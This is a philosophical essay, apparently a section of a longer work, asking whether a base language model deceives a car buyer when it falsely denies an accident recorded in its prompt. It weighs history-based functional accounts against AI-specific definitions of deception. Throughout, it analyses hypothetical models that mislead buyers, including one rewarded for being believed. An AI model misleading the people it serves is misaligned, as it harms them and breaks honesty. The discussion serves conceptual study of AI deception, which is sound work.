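Krstić supports this with an example from Davidson. A man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His reason for flipping the switch explains why the light came on but not why the prowler was alerted. Similarly, Mele's reason for speaking explains his words but not his son's false belief. A defender of the history-based account would say that the network's training likewise explains its words but not the buyer's false belief.

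The account has more difficulty accepting that the reply is a lie. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) lists three features of a typical lie. The statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Kneer describes an early experiment in which Coleman and Kay found that the speaker's disbelief mattered most to people and falsity mattered least. Falsity is the only one of the three features that the reply in the car sale certainly has. A buyer who later finds the repair record may still call the message a lie. The defender can agree if the buyer means a false sentence of the kind liars write, but the buyer is claiming much more if she means that something disbelieved the sentence and sent it to fool her.

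Blame is easier to explain. The seller was careless to connect a text predictor to an inbox and never look at the answers. Careless people can be to blame for false beliefs without having deceived anyone, as when a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle.

### What people say about machines that lie

Kneer gave participants a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, he says she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence. In some versions the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his answer was true by accident.

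The sample, after exclusions, was 333 people from the United States. When the answer was false, 92 per cent said that Ken had lied, whether he was a man or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent still said that the man had lied and 64 per cent that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the man in both versions.

The participants distinguished lying from deceiving. Nearly all of them said that Ken had actually deceived the guest when his answer was false, but fewer than 20 per cent said so when it was accidentally true.

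This result may not help the objector, because the story attributes a liar's thoughts to the robot. Participants only had to accept that Ken had these thoughts, whereas the dispute about base models is partly about whether they have any such thoughts. The experiment also had no version in which Ken sincerely but wrongly says that the manager is out. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether people who said that Ken deceived the guest were responding to his attempt to deceive or only to the guest's false belief.

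One detail helps the objector more. When the answer was false, the share of participants who called it a lie was about 10 per cent higher than the share who saw an intention to deceive. Some people may therefore be willing to call an answer a lie even when they see no intention to deceive.

People's readiness to attribute mental states to machines also depends on the setting. According to Kneer, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that in moral contexts people ascribe knowledge to artificial agents about as readily as to human beings. But when a machine has made a painting, people are much less willing to say that it wanted to make one. Readers may be more inclined to imagine that a machine has a mind when the story is about wrongdoing.

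Rosero, Dula and colleagues found less agreement in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024). Each of 498 people read one of three stories. In one, a robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although it knows that he died about three years ago. Of the 169 people who read this story, 93 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, 38 said it wasn't, and 38 were unsure. In another, a robot that cannot feel anything tells a co-worker that it will be sore tomorrow, and 92 of 166 people called that deceptive.

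On a scale from −100 to 100, the average approval was 22.7 for the lie about the husband and −39.3 for the remark about soreness. People found the two about equally deceptive but approved of only one, so they weren't using "deceptive" merely to express disapproval.

In the remaining story, a cleaning robot secretly filmed the guest in a rented house. Of the story's 161 readers, 117 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, but 111 also named the property's owner or manager as a deceiver. People can evidently call a machine's behaviour deceptive while attributing the deceit to whoever set it up. The car-sale example rules out a dishonest owner, but a reader may imagine one anyway.

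A survey of 220 ChatGPT users is closer to the case of language models. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked who was responsible for ChatGPT's potentially misleading output. About 50 per cent chose the designers or creators, 21 per cent ChatGPT itself, and 10 per cent the users. However, the survey included only people who reported having received deceptive responses, most commonly oversimplified answers, so the results don't show how many users would have chosen the word "deceptive" themselves.

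People can also blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They placed AI systems in general between inanimate objects and ants in their capacity to plan and act. Yet they judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

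None of these studies tested a base model, and none varied whether a machine's behaviour had been selected because it was misleading. Participants also weren't asked what the behaviour was *for*, so the studies can't show whether people's judgements of function depend on a thing's origin.

### The character who lies

The judgement that the seller in the text is lying fits an influential view of language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" wants to know about an astronaut, but the bare model only computes which words are likely to follow. Similarly, "No, never" can be a good continuation of the document even when it is a bad answer to the buyer.

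Shanahan argues that even a complete, simple question-answering system has no communicative intent, because it doesn't know that a person will read its answer, let alone how the answer will affect that person's beliefs. He also claims that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. That now looks too strong, since Du and colleagues found a direction in a base model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. But a network could carry information about which statements are true and still not know that there is anyone to mislead.

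In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung describe the role-play view that Shanahan and colleagues developed from such ideas in 2023. An audience can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without attributing that belief to the actor. Likewise, people can attribute beliefs and aims to a character that a model plays without attributing them to the model. A human actor also has beliefs and aims of their own, but on this view the model has none.

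Shanahan and colleagues also use the example of a car sale. Someone maliciously prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the model's weights encode the true values. The chatbot behaves much like a person who wants buyers to believe something false, but only the character it plays has that intention.

In the inbox example, the character is the seller whose side of the correspondence the model continues. He has read the file, he wants to sell the car, and he denies the accident. A history-based account is compatible with saying that this character lies, just as Iago lies to Othello. But Iago doesn't deceive the audience, and a fictional seller can't deceive the buyer, who is a real person. The role-play view therefore explains why the reply looks like a lie, but doesn't settle whether anything deceived the buyer.

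On a related view, which Berger and Dung call the persona selection view, the network learns during pretraining to represent the beliefs and desires of the people in its text, because this helps it predict what they will write. If so, a representation of the seller's wish to mislead could help cause the reply. Artiga and Paternotte allow that intentions can confer functions, so the reply might seem to have the function of misleading, which would make claim (2) false.

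But representing an intention doesn't require having it. A novelist also has to work out what a lying character wants others to believe, and doing so doesn't make the novelist want anyone to believe it.

It may be hard to tell whether a network is role-playing or behaving intentionally. Berger and Dung think this difficulty is inherent, and that it is often unclear what role-play views predict. They note that Shanahan has since suggested that some dialogue agents may be best interpreted in intentional terms.

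A buyer who doesn't know that a program generated the text is like someone who mistakes a play for a conversation. Her false belief about who is writing to her helps produce her false belief about the car, because she gives a seller's word more weight than a line of fiction.

Her belief about the writer also has a different cause, namely that the script sends the text in the seller's name. If sellers keep such scripts because buyers respond better when they think a person has answered, the impersonation has the function of misleading. It can then count as deceptive on a history-based account even if the denial does not. The example doesn't specify that sellers keep the scripts for this reason, but part of the impression of deceit may come from the impersonation.

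### Readers who know they are pretending, and readers who don't

Mallory (2023) goes further in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, arguing that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless. Many theories of meaning require a speaker who intends to communicate, follows social conventions or has the right causal connections to the world. He accepts the case that chatbots don't meet these requirements, but he doesn't conclude that everyone who talks to them is confused, because he thinks people treat the text as meaningful in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character.

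Objects can play a part in such a game whatever their makers intended. A banana can be Brutus's dagger even if the farmer who grew it never intended that use. Cracks in a rock could even spell out a story, and people could enjoy it knowing that nobody wrote it.

Make-believe can also teach people about the world. Someone who pictures Italy as a boot can learn where the town of Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch. A buyer who knows that a program writes the replies can learn about the car from them in the same way, and a false reply will mislead her as a faulty map would.

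The buyer who thinks that the seller is typing isn't playing any game. Mallory grants that some people are deluded about chatbots and denies only that delusion is necessary or normal. On his view, this buyer has mistaken meaningless text for testimony, like a hiker who mistakes cracks in a rock for a written warning. The reply is not a lie, because it isn't literally a statement.

This conclusion depends on the reply being meaningless, which Grindrod's view contradicts. But even if the reply is a meaningful false statement, it isn't necessarily a lie.

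### Changing one feature of the sale

Several features of the car sale could make it seem deceitful, and changing them one at a time helps show which ones matter. None of the studies described above tested these variations, so the judgments about them are the author's own.

Suppose first that the file contains no repair record, but the model still writes "No, never". The buyer is just as mistaken as before, yet calling the reply a lie now seems wrong. The two cases differ only in whether the prompt contains the truth. This suggests that the impression of deceit doesn't come only from the buyer's false belief, which helps the objector.

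But a network that ignored the record would write the same reply in both cases, for the same reasons. If the impression of deceit still changed, it would depend on what is in the file, not on anything the network did with it.

Now suppose we put the record back and replace the model with a program that types random characters, and it happens to type "No, never." If it chooses from 95 characters, the chance of this is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹. The buyer can't tell the difference and believes the denial. Once we know where the words came from, we aren't tempted to say that the program deceived her, except perhaps in the sense that she was mistaken.

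The random program shows that the words and their effect are not enough. Its denial came about by chance, as Swampman did, and here intuition agrees with the history-based account. (Swampman's body is organised so that he can go on behaving like Davidson, however, while the program will probably type gibberish next.)

The change removes both the reply's sensitivity to the seller's situation and its descent from human writing. The parrot in the dealer's office helps separate the two, because it learned its words from real lies and doesn't seem to deceive the buyer either. This suggests that descent from lies doesn't produce the impression of deceit.

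Suppose instead that every message from the model carries a notice that a text-prediction program wrote it and nobody checked it. Many buyers would trust the reply less, but suppose this buyer believes it just as firmly, so that only the notice differs. It now seems more natural to say that she relied on a bad tool than that something deceived her. The notice removes the imagined person behind the message, so that person probably accounts for part of the original impression of deceit.

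Knowing that a program produced a text may not entirely stop people from imagining a person behind it. Mallory discusses ELIZA, an early chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. By contrast, Language Log's *AI deception?* points out that people wrote poker and bridge programs for decades without anyone anthropomorphising them in the same way. Poker involves bluffing, so fluent conversation may do more than misleading behaviour to make people imagine a deceiver.

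The final case replaces the model with a twin that has the same weights but acquired them through rewards for being believed, so the two differ only in their history. If we haven't heard about the rewards, we will judge the two sales alike, but this proves little, because we know of no difference between them.

When we know both twins' histories, we are inclined to say that the rewarded twin deceives, but we hesitate to say so of the other. We may be reacting to whoever chose the rewards. To rule this out, suppose that a script reinforced whatever replies led to a sale and nobody noticed that they were false. The difference between the twins then seems smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The rewarded twin still gives its denial because it fooled earlier buyers, which makes it more like a swindler's denial than the other twin's is.

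Other people may judge the twins differently, and a version of Kneer's experiment could test this. Participants would read about one of the twins, or about an honest human seller who had never heard of the crash. They would then answer separately whether the buyer was mistaken, whether the program or seller deceived her, and whether anyone was to blame. Suppose 60 per cent said that the unrewarded twin deceived the buyer. If only 10 per cent said so of the honest seller, the objector would have evidence that the intuition responds to more than the buyer's mistake. If 60 per cent said so of the honest seller too, participants would probably be using "deceive" in Mele's sense, which a history-based account can accept.

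## How defenders of historical functions answer, and whether the answers carry over

If most people in the experiment with the twins said that the unrewarded twin deceived the buyer too, a defender of the history-based account might still deny that this counts against the account. Philosophers who derive the content of thoughts from history have faced unfavourable intuitions since the 1980s, and some argue that what people would say about Swampman has no bearing on their theory. But their arguments concern thought rather than deception, and they are about an imaginary creature.

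### Imaginary cases and actual ones

The best-known answer compares thought with water. People first identified water by its everyday role, as the colourless, tasteless liquid that flows in rivers and is safe to drink. Chemists then discovered that H₂O fills this role. A different compound, XYZ, might fill it on some imaginary planet, but this is no objection to chemistry, because chemists only claim to know what fills the role in the actual world. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) makes the same kind of claim about beliefs and desires. We recognise them by what they do, and in the actual world the states that do it are products of selection. On this view, an imaginary Swampman whose states do the same things without a history of selection is no objection to the theory.

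In 1996 Papineau had held that a good theory could overrule intuition and that Swampman lacks beliefs. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would then be all right to kill swamp people for meat. Papineau first answered that swamp people might still be conscious. The student replied that most people don't think an animal's consciousness is enough to make killing it wrong. On Papineau's later view, nobody's intuition needs overruling, because we care about the role, and Swampman's states would fill it. A defender can even say that Swampman has beliefs, if "belief" applies to whatever fills the role in the imagined situation.

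However, this reply makes actual cases more dangerous. Papineau accepts that if there were plenty of real swamp people, the states that fill the belief role wouldn't be products of selection, and his theory would be false. He still held in 2022, in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, that the comparison with water depends on Swampman being imaginary. He does allow for a few actual exceptions. Some molecules in any river are HDO, with a heavier form of hydrogen in place of one of the ordinary atoms. Papineau suggests that chemists could decide that HDO isn't water, if this made their theory simpler or more unified. (In practice they count it as a kind of water, so another way to deal with an exception is to widen the kind.)

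Base models exist, so a defender can't dismiss them the way Papineau dismisses Swampman. But they threaten the defender's view only if their false statements fill the everyday role of deception. That role involves more than causing false beliefs, because an honest mistake does that too. The objector still has to argue that the reply in the car sale is neither a mistake nor a side effect.

If the objector succeeds, a defender might treat the model's false denials as Papineau treats HDO, because few people use base models directly and these denials would be rare among the misleading messages people receive. This position would be uncomfortable because it would depend on business decisions. If thousands of sellers connected their inboxes to base models next year, the exceptions would no longer be rare and the definition would be hard to defend.

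Artiga and Paternotte can't dismiss a counterexample to their definition, such as the inbox, just because it is imaginary. Their own argument against requiring benefit or harm relies partly on invented animals, such as ants that trick other workers into killing their own queen, and they said that possible cases were enough for their purpose.

Philosophers have looked for real cases like Swampman before. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, contends that Swampman can't be dismissed for being fictitious, and offers a similar argument that doesn't need a fictitious creature. Richmond groups it with arguments about real organisms whose traits are too new for selection to have favoured them. He complains that defenders can dispute such cases endlessly, for example by suggesting that an older mechanism gives the new trait its content or that the trait had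 a similar enough forerunner. The base model has drawn similar replies, since its denials might inherit a function from human lies or derive one from the training software. Richmond prefers Swampman because the thought experiment controls exactly what the creature lacks. The two copies of a network with identical weights offer nearly as much control, and an engineer could build them.

### What one liar reveals about another

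Millikan has a reason for setting Swampman aside that doesn't depend only on his being imaginary. She thinks sciences study what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind are alike for a good reason, so a scientist can examine a few and learn about the rest. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful mutations.

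Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they have the same inner structure. Davidson and you belong to another, the human species. But it doesn't follow that you and Swampman share a kind. We can infer from facts about human beings that Davidson salivates, and then infer that Swampman does too, but nothing about human beings caused Swampman to be like them. Millikan adds that tiny physical changes could turn any swamp person into a starfish or the Eiffel Tower, with no natural place to stop. She concludes that no empirical science could cover both you and Swampman unless it also covered every other physical object.

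Unlike Swampman, a base model is connected to human beings, because it learned from their writing. Someone who has studied dishonest car dealers could probably predict the model's excuses and their wording, and these predictions would succeed for a good reason. By Millikan's test, a science could cover both the dealers and the model, so the argument for excluding Swampman seems to support including the model.

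A defender can reply that a real kind supports only some inferences. As Millikan says, you can't learn the exact number of spots on one bullfrog by looking at another. The model mostly shares dishonest dealers' way of writing, and honest dealers share much of that too. A theory of deception also has to cover fireflies and snakes, which don't write. Like swindlers, these animals depend on their victims. Artiga and Paternotte mention the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that deception starts to be selected against when it becomes too common. They compare this to lying, which a society can survive only in moderation. A base model's false denials need not follow this pattern. The model could send one to every buyer for years, and nothing the buyers learned would change its weights.

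In this form, the reply applies to a real machine as well as to Swampman, but it depends on which inferences we want the concept of deception to support. A psychologist who studies how wording creates trust should group the dealer with the model, while someone who studies why false signals stay rare should separate them.

Papineau discusses a related objection from Peter Schulte. Being H₂O, rather than covering 71 per cent of the Earth, is what makes something water, because it explains the properties by which we recognise water. Schulte argues that a history of selection can't explain a thought's present properties in this way, since Swampman's states have the same properties without the history. Papineau concedes that such histories may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, but he maintains that they are crucial to its being a unified natural kind, and that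 Schulte takes too narrow a view of what can unify a kind.

Deception gives Schulte's objection some force. The flash of a *Photuris* female fools males because it looks like the flash of a mate, and it would fool them equally well if it had arisen yesterday. But we also need to explain why deception depends on being believed, and the flash's present appearance doesn't explain that.

### A cow, a squirrel and a car

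Karen Neander's *Swampman Meets Swampcow* (1996) answers the Swampman argument by imagining a chance duplicate of a cow. The duplicate would look like a cow and might even give milk, but it wouldn't be one, because biologists assign animals to species by descent. By the same definition, Swampman isn't human. As Millikan reports it, Neander's point is that philosophers should not tamper with the biologists' definition. If a science can overrule our first impression that the duplicate is a cow, perhaps it can also overrule our first impression that Swampman has thoughts.

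This reply is weaker for deception, because science has no settled definition of it. The usual definitions in biology mention the sender's benefit but not the signal's origin, and Artiga and Paternotte proposed their definition as a correction to these. An appeal to scientific authority would therefore weaken their account more than support it.

Millikan agrees with Neander about how biologists define species, but asks why anyone should care. She thinks people who argue about such cases have to show that they aren't merely arguing about words. She uses an example from the philosopher William James, in which some campers walked round a tree to get a better look at a squirrel, which kept moving round the trunk so that its belly always faced them. They disagreed about whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Anyone who does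 the first usually does the second too, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether doing only the first counts as going round.

The dispute about the car sale may be only about the word "deceive". When people deceive, they usually produce convincing falsehoods that suit the situation, and these falsehoods usually have the function of misleading. If the model's reply is a convincing falsehood that suits the situation but lacks that function, ordinary usage may not settle whether it deceives. To show that the dispute is about more than a word, the defender of historical functions needs to explain what we would lose by classifying the reply with the seller's lie.

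Fred Dretske, another defender of historical theories, tried to change the intuition instead. In his example, which the conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* recounts, a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't have the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank, so Dretske concludes that it doesn't represent the fuel level. He expects us to agree and then to say something similar about Swampman.

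The example can be adapted to deception. Suppose a crook had wound back the odometer of the original car from 150,000 to 60,000 kilometres. The duplicate would also show 60,000, although nobody has ever driven it. Someone who finds the duplicate and trusts its reading would be wrong about the car, but it would be odd to say that the odometer deceived her. The same reading on the original car is part of a fraud. The historical verdict seems natural here, perhaps because we are used to asking who made a machine and why.

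A base model is a machine too, so this intuition may be a better guide to the car sale than intuitions about a man in a swamp. But people built the model, partly from the words of crooks, whereas a whirlwind made the machine in Dretske's example, so the example can't show whether a lie copied from those words keeps its function.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* also suggests how to talk about things that lack the relevant function. A hiker might pick up a rock that happens to have the layout of Davidson's house and use it to find the kitchen. The rock doesn't represent the house, but it is accurate by luck, so for practical purposes the hiker can treat it as a model of the house. Similarly, a defender can treat the language model's reply as a lie when warning buyers or disconnecting the inbox, and still deny that the reply has the function of misleading. This makes the denial easier to accept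 but doesn't show that it is true.

### Functions acquired on the spot

Some philosophers soften the historical requirement instead of defending its consequences for Swampman. Lalor keeps the rule that a structure gets its function from whatever explains its continued presence, but argues that a structure can acquire a function this way within a single act. Suppose Swampman appears while a fly is buzzing round him. He waves his hand, follows the fly with his eyes and keeps waving because it is still there. The states that control his hand receive feedback from the world, and this feedback helps cause them to continue. Lalor thinks this is enough to make those states about the fly.

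Neander and Millikan had held that Swampman couldn't learn anything, because he lacks evolved capacities such as seeing edges. Neander allowed him only "replica-learning". Lalor answers that this arbitrarily privileges evolution over other causes. If Swampman's visual system keeps working on a tree's outline because its activity matches the real edges, that match is a good reason for its persistence.

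By Lalor's standard, the model might acquire a function of misleading during one correspondence. The buyer answers the first "No, never" with "Great, I'll come on Saturday", and later asks again about accidents. Her trusting answer is now part of the document the model continues. Suppose the probability of a denial has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. To find out why, an experimenter could replace her answer with "I don't believe you". If the probability fell back to 0.7, her belief would have helped to sustain the denial, and the second denial would have a short history of the kind Lalor requires. If it stayed at 0.9, the model was probably just repeating itself.

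Short-term selection wouldn't apply to the first denial, because the script sends the message only when it is complete, so the buyer can't affect it while the model is writing. An objector who wants a case without any selection can therefore concentrate on that message. Richmond makes a similar move with Swampman by sending him to the laboratory sooner, before Swampman has had time to learn anything. He also thinks that if a few minutes of selection are enough to give something a function, it is hard to see why supporters of short-term selection also thought that evolution mattered.

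In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised" that are often confused. Something is historically optimised if an actual process, such as evolution or gradient descent, shaped it for a purpose. It is structurally optimised if assuming a purpose is a good way to predict its features. Swampman is structurally optimised for survival, since we can predict a great deal about his body by supposing that each part helps to keep him alive. On the structural reading, his thoughts have meaning, but so do gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2". Demski regards the reading we use as a matter of choice. He could also accept the historical reading and deny that Swampman's thoughts refer to anything, since a creature that requires a miracle hardly matters for AI safety, but this reason doesn't apply to base models, which already exist.

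On a structural account of deception, the car-sale reply would be deceptive if the hypothesis that the model aims to mislead the buyer better predicted what the model writes than rival hypotheses did. The obvious rival is that the model writes what sellers usually write. Both hypotheses predict "No, never", so that reply isn't evidence for one over the other.

The two hypotheses could predict different replies if the buyer has a workshop photograph of the damaged car. A flat denial would no longer fool her, though many sellers in the corpus might still try one. Suppose the imitation hypothesis gives a flat denial a probability of 0.6 and the misleading hypothesis gives it 0.1. If the model writes one anyway, the odds shift by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6 towards imitation. If it claims that the photograph shows a different car, the odds shift towards the misleading hypothesis. One exchange wouldn't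 prove much, because skilful liars in the corpus also adapt their stories. But experiments can at least address this version of the question, and its answer doesn't depend on how the model acquired its weights. A defender of the history-based account who adopted this version would have given up claim (1).

### A population that starts misleading overnight

Defenders also have a precedent that involves no miracle and no mind. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes some animals in a population misuse an existing signal. They raise the case against Gregory McWhirter, who judges whether a signal is deceptive by comparing its use with the typical use in the population at the time. On his definition, the mutants' signals are deceptive immediately.

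Suppose that 20 monkeys in a group of 100 wake up one morning with a tendency to give the leopard call whenever they find fruit. The other monkeys run for the trees, and the callers eat the fruit. Artiga and Paternotte consider the first morning's calls a kind of collective error, not deception, because the calls didn't become common by misleading anyone. On their view, if the habit spreads because it works, the calls of later generations will be deceptive, even if they sound exactly the same. McWhirter could point out that the first callers already benefit and that their habit is likely to spread. Artiga and Paternotte answer that this makes his definition forward-looking, whereas unintended deception depends on the past.

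Of the cases that defenders discuss, this one is closest to the base model. Like the monkeys, the model uses a signal that other speakers have made trustworthy, and it misleads people from the start. The habit is also systematic, since every copy of the model has it. But the monkeys' habit arose by chance, while the model learned its habit partly from liars. The verdict therefore carries over only if the model's denials haven't inherited the function of the lies it learned from.

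It might seem to conflict with the Extensional Condition, Artiga and Paternotte's wish to find deception where science and common sense do. They want this partly out of charity, because otherwise most people who study deception would be deeply confused about it.

The condition counts against them only if the model's reply is an agreed example of deception. Neither the surveys about machines nor Abdulhai and colleagues' scores for base models show that it is, because none of them compared deception with an honest mistake. Artiga and Paternotte treat the Error Condition as a strict requirement, so they give little weight to usage that ignores this difference.

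The conflict would be serious if people continued to distinguish the model's reply from an honest mistake and still called the reply deception. Artiga and Paternotte would then need to show what their definition gains by excluding the reply. They couldn't use the mutant monkeys to show this, because anyone who thinks the model deceives will probably think the monkeys do too.

### What the history explains

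The most promising gain from a historical definition is explanatory. If a false signal exists because it misleads, its history explains why it persists and suggests what would happen if it no longer misled anyone. A definition that ignores history would group this signal with others that persist for different reasons.

Richmond offers a way to test such claims. He agrees with Millikan that nobody has shown Swampman to be an *example* of something that has representations, but he thinks Swampman can still illustrate how an explanation works. Suppose a student believes that quantum mechanics requires conscious observers. A teacher could ask them to imagine a universe with a physics laboratory but no conscious beings. The experiments would come out the same and the physicists' explanations would still fit, so consciousness plays no part in those explanations. The imaginary universe doesn't have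 to be possible. Similarly, researchers who study how toads catch prey use pieces of cardboard without supposing that the cardboard is a worm.

Richmond applies this method to history by imagining that Davidson is sent to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without the scientists being told which is which. Both teams would record brain activity, build models and explain how their subject remembers things or finds his way around. Richmond sees no way in which the team studying Swampman would do worse. He infers that explanations of this kind don't rely on selection history, although he allows that explanations of how a brain evolved obviously do.

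The test is easier to run with networks. One laboratory could study the twin trained by prediction and another the twin trained with rewards, with the weights of both frozen. Each could measure how the repair record affects the replies, search for signs that the network encodes the truth, and switch off parts of it. They would get the same results because the networks are identical. If "deceptive" is meant to explain what a network writes, then by Richmond's reasoning its definition shouldn't mention the network's past.

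Papineau defends historical functions by comparing the mind to a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. If you know only that the machine spins cotton, you will understand its quirks much better once you learn that it was built as a bicycle. Someone who already knew everything the machine could do would learn nothing more about its abilities from its history, but nobody knows that much about a network with billions of weights. A buyer who learns that developers rewarded a network for being believed therefore has good reason to distrust what it says about a car's rust and mileage too, even if it has been tested only on accidents.

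This shows that history is useful evidence, but not that it belongs in the definition. A patient's years of smoking help a doctor predict lung cancer, but lung cancer in someone who never smoked is still lung cancer. Papineau acknowledges in his 2022 paper that rival theories can treat selection as a cause of representation without making it part of what representation is. The twins make the problem worse, because once we know their weights are the same, what we learn from one twin's rewards applies equally to the other, which never received any.

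A better defence is that an animal's traits can be frozen too. If birds learned to tell stick insects from twigs, a living stick insect couldn't change its shape in response. The birds would eat more of the insects with today's twig-like shape, and later generations might look different. Selection explains why stick insects have this shape and how the lineage would respond to more discerning birds, but not what an individual insect will do. We shouldn't expect a frozen network's history to explain more than that.

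Suppose two companies sell inbox software and replace their models every year. One trains each new version on replies that buyers believed, while the other pretrains on newly collected web text. This year both models give the false denial with a probability of 0.7. Then the government opens a free register of accidents, and buyers stop believing denials. The first company's next version might give the denial with a probability of 0.1, because buyers believed few denials. The second company's version might stay near 0.7 until human sellers change what they write and the new text reaches the corpus. A researcher could predict this difference from the selection histories, but not by examining this year's two models.

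The objector can answer that the prediction depends on continuing training, not on past training. If both companies closed tomorrow and left their last models running, buyers' disbelief would change neither model, and knowing how their histories differ would no longer help predict what they write. The defender could require that selection be recent. Artiga and Paternotte favour such a view, which they take from Godfrey-Smith, and admit that there may be no principled way to say how recent it must be. On this view, the first company's abandoned model would at first deceive buyers but, after some unspecified date, only mislead them. If the defender sets no limit, the model will go on deceiving people for as long as it runs, because of a process that no longer affects anything it does. That position is consistent, just as a burn remains a sunburn after dark, but the defender can't justify it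 by saying that it helps explain future behaviour.

So the explanatory argument is strongest where selection continues. Teaching buyers to check the register would eventually remove denials that persist because people believe them. It would do much less about denials that a model learned from old text, which developers would have to change through the training data. This difference in remedies is a good practical reason to have a concept for misleading behavior that is maintained by selection. The objector can accept that concept and still ask why only that behavior should count as "deception".

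## What definitions without selection history say about the same output

The history-based account doesn't classify the car-sale reply as deception unless the reply inherited its function from human lies. This counts against the account only if some rival definition has a good reason to classify the reply as deception and still distinguishes deception from error. Several rival definitions don't mention past selection, and researchers wrote some of them specifically for AI.

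The honest seller who has never heard of the crash is a test case for all of these definitions. A definition that counts his mistaken "No, never" as deceptive fails the Error Condition, no matter how well it fits the model.

### What the sender gains

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, on which a signal is deceptive if:

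1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller,
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and is appropriate if Y means X, and
3. X is not the case.

In the firefly's case, Y is the predator's flash and X is the presence of a willing mate. Kenton and colleagues add only that Y may be the withholding of a signal, because they want AI systems to cooperate with people and would regard strategic silence as a failure to cooperate.

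Kenton and colleagues class a false signal that brings no benefit as an error rather than deception. For an AI system, they suggest measuring benefit by the training objective, as lower loss or higher reward. They separate error from deception because developers can control what benefits a system but can't hope to eliminate every error, since some happen by chance.

Such a benefit is hard to find in the car sale. While the inbox is running, no program computes a loss or changes the weights. Someone could calculate the loss afterwards, but the loss on "No, never" depends only on the words in a corpus, whereas the definition requires the buyer's *response* to benefit the model.

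The buyer's response could matter if the loss calculation included her next message. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the first token of her trusting reply, but would have given only 0.2 to the first token of her reply to an honest answer. The losses would be 0.69 and 1.61, so fooling her would make her easier to predict. But a model would get the same benefit from boring her into a predictable reply. This benefit also couldn't have shaped the model during pretraining, because its predictions never affected what came next.

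Kenton and colleagues mention another possible measure, the mesa-objective, which is a goal that a trained network may pursue and that can differ from the objective its developers used in training. Researchers would infer it from the network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If the model acted in many settings as though it wanted to close deals, the buyer's payment would benefit it. The base models in the house-sale experiment showed little sign of this. If the inferred goal is only to write what the seller would write, the model has achieved it before the buyer reads the text, so the payment would not benefit it.

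The car's owner clearly gains from the reply. If we treat the owner, the script and the model as a single sender, the reply meets all the conditions. But the honest seller's mistake meets them too, because it gets him a better price. Requiring a benefit therefore excludes only the mistakes that don't benefit the sender. A biologist might answer that the signal has to benefit its senders regularly, not just by luck. That is sensible, but a regular benefit that keeps a signal in use is very close to a history of selection.

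The definition also depends on history if each network's training objective determines what benefits it. By that standard, a buyer's trust benefits the rewarded twin and makes no difference to the other, so this version of the definition classifies the twins differently, just as the history-based account does.

### Potential gains and instructions

The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) loosens the requirement. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief doesn't match the signaller's own. The survey includes indirect gains, such as continued use of a system, so the reply might count as deceptive if the owner keeps the model connected because the car sold.

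A condition this broad could include any mistake that pleases someone, such as a chatbot inventing a scholarly reference in an answer the user likes. Chen and colleagues treat this as an error with an incidental benefit. They count a falsehood as deceptive if it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the signaller, recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do.

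The car-sale model could repeat its denial in every similar correspondence, but with fixed weights the tendency can't strengthen. Chen and colleagues take persistence as a sign that a pattern is learned or optimised, which makes their definition ambiguous. If the pattern must be optimised for its effect on receivers, the definition relies on a selection history and the base model doesn't meet it. If any learned pattern is enough, a superstition that a model learned from its corpus meets this part of the definition just as a lie does.

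Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoid the ambiguity by defining benefit in terms of the prompt. An output is deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and if a trusting, rational recipient would help fulfil the model's instructions by acting on it. The model's past doesn't matter, so the definition treats the twins alike. The honest seller doesn't count as deceptive because the truth wasn't available to him.

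The repair record gives the car-sale model access to the truth, but a base model has no instructions from which to infer a goal. If the script began each document with the line "The seller needs to get rid of this car by Friday", one could infer a goal from that line, and the same denial would count as deceptive. Without it, the goal is only something readers assume about people who advertise cars.

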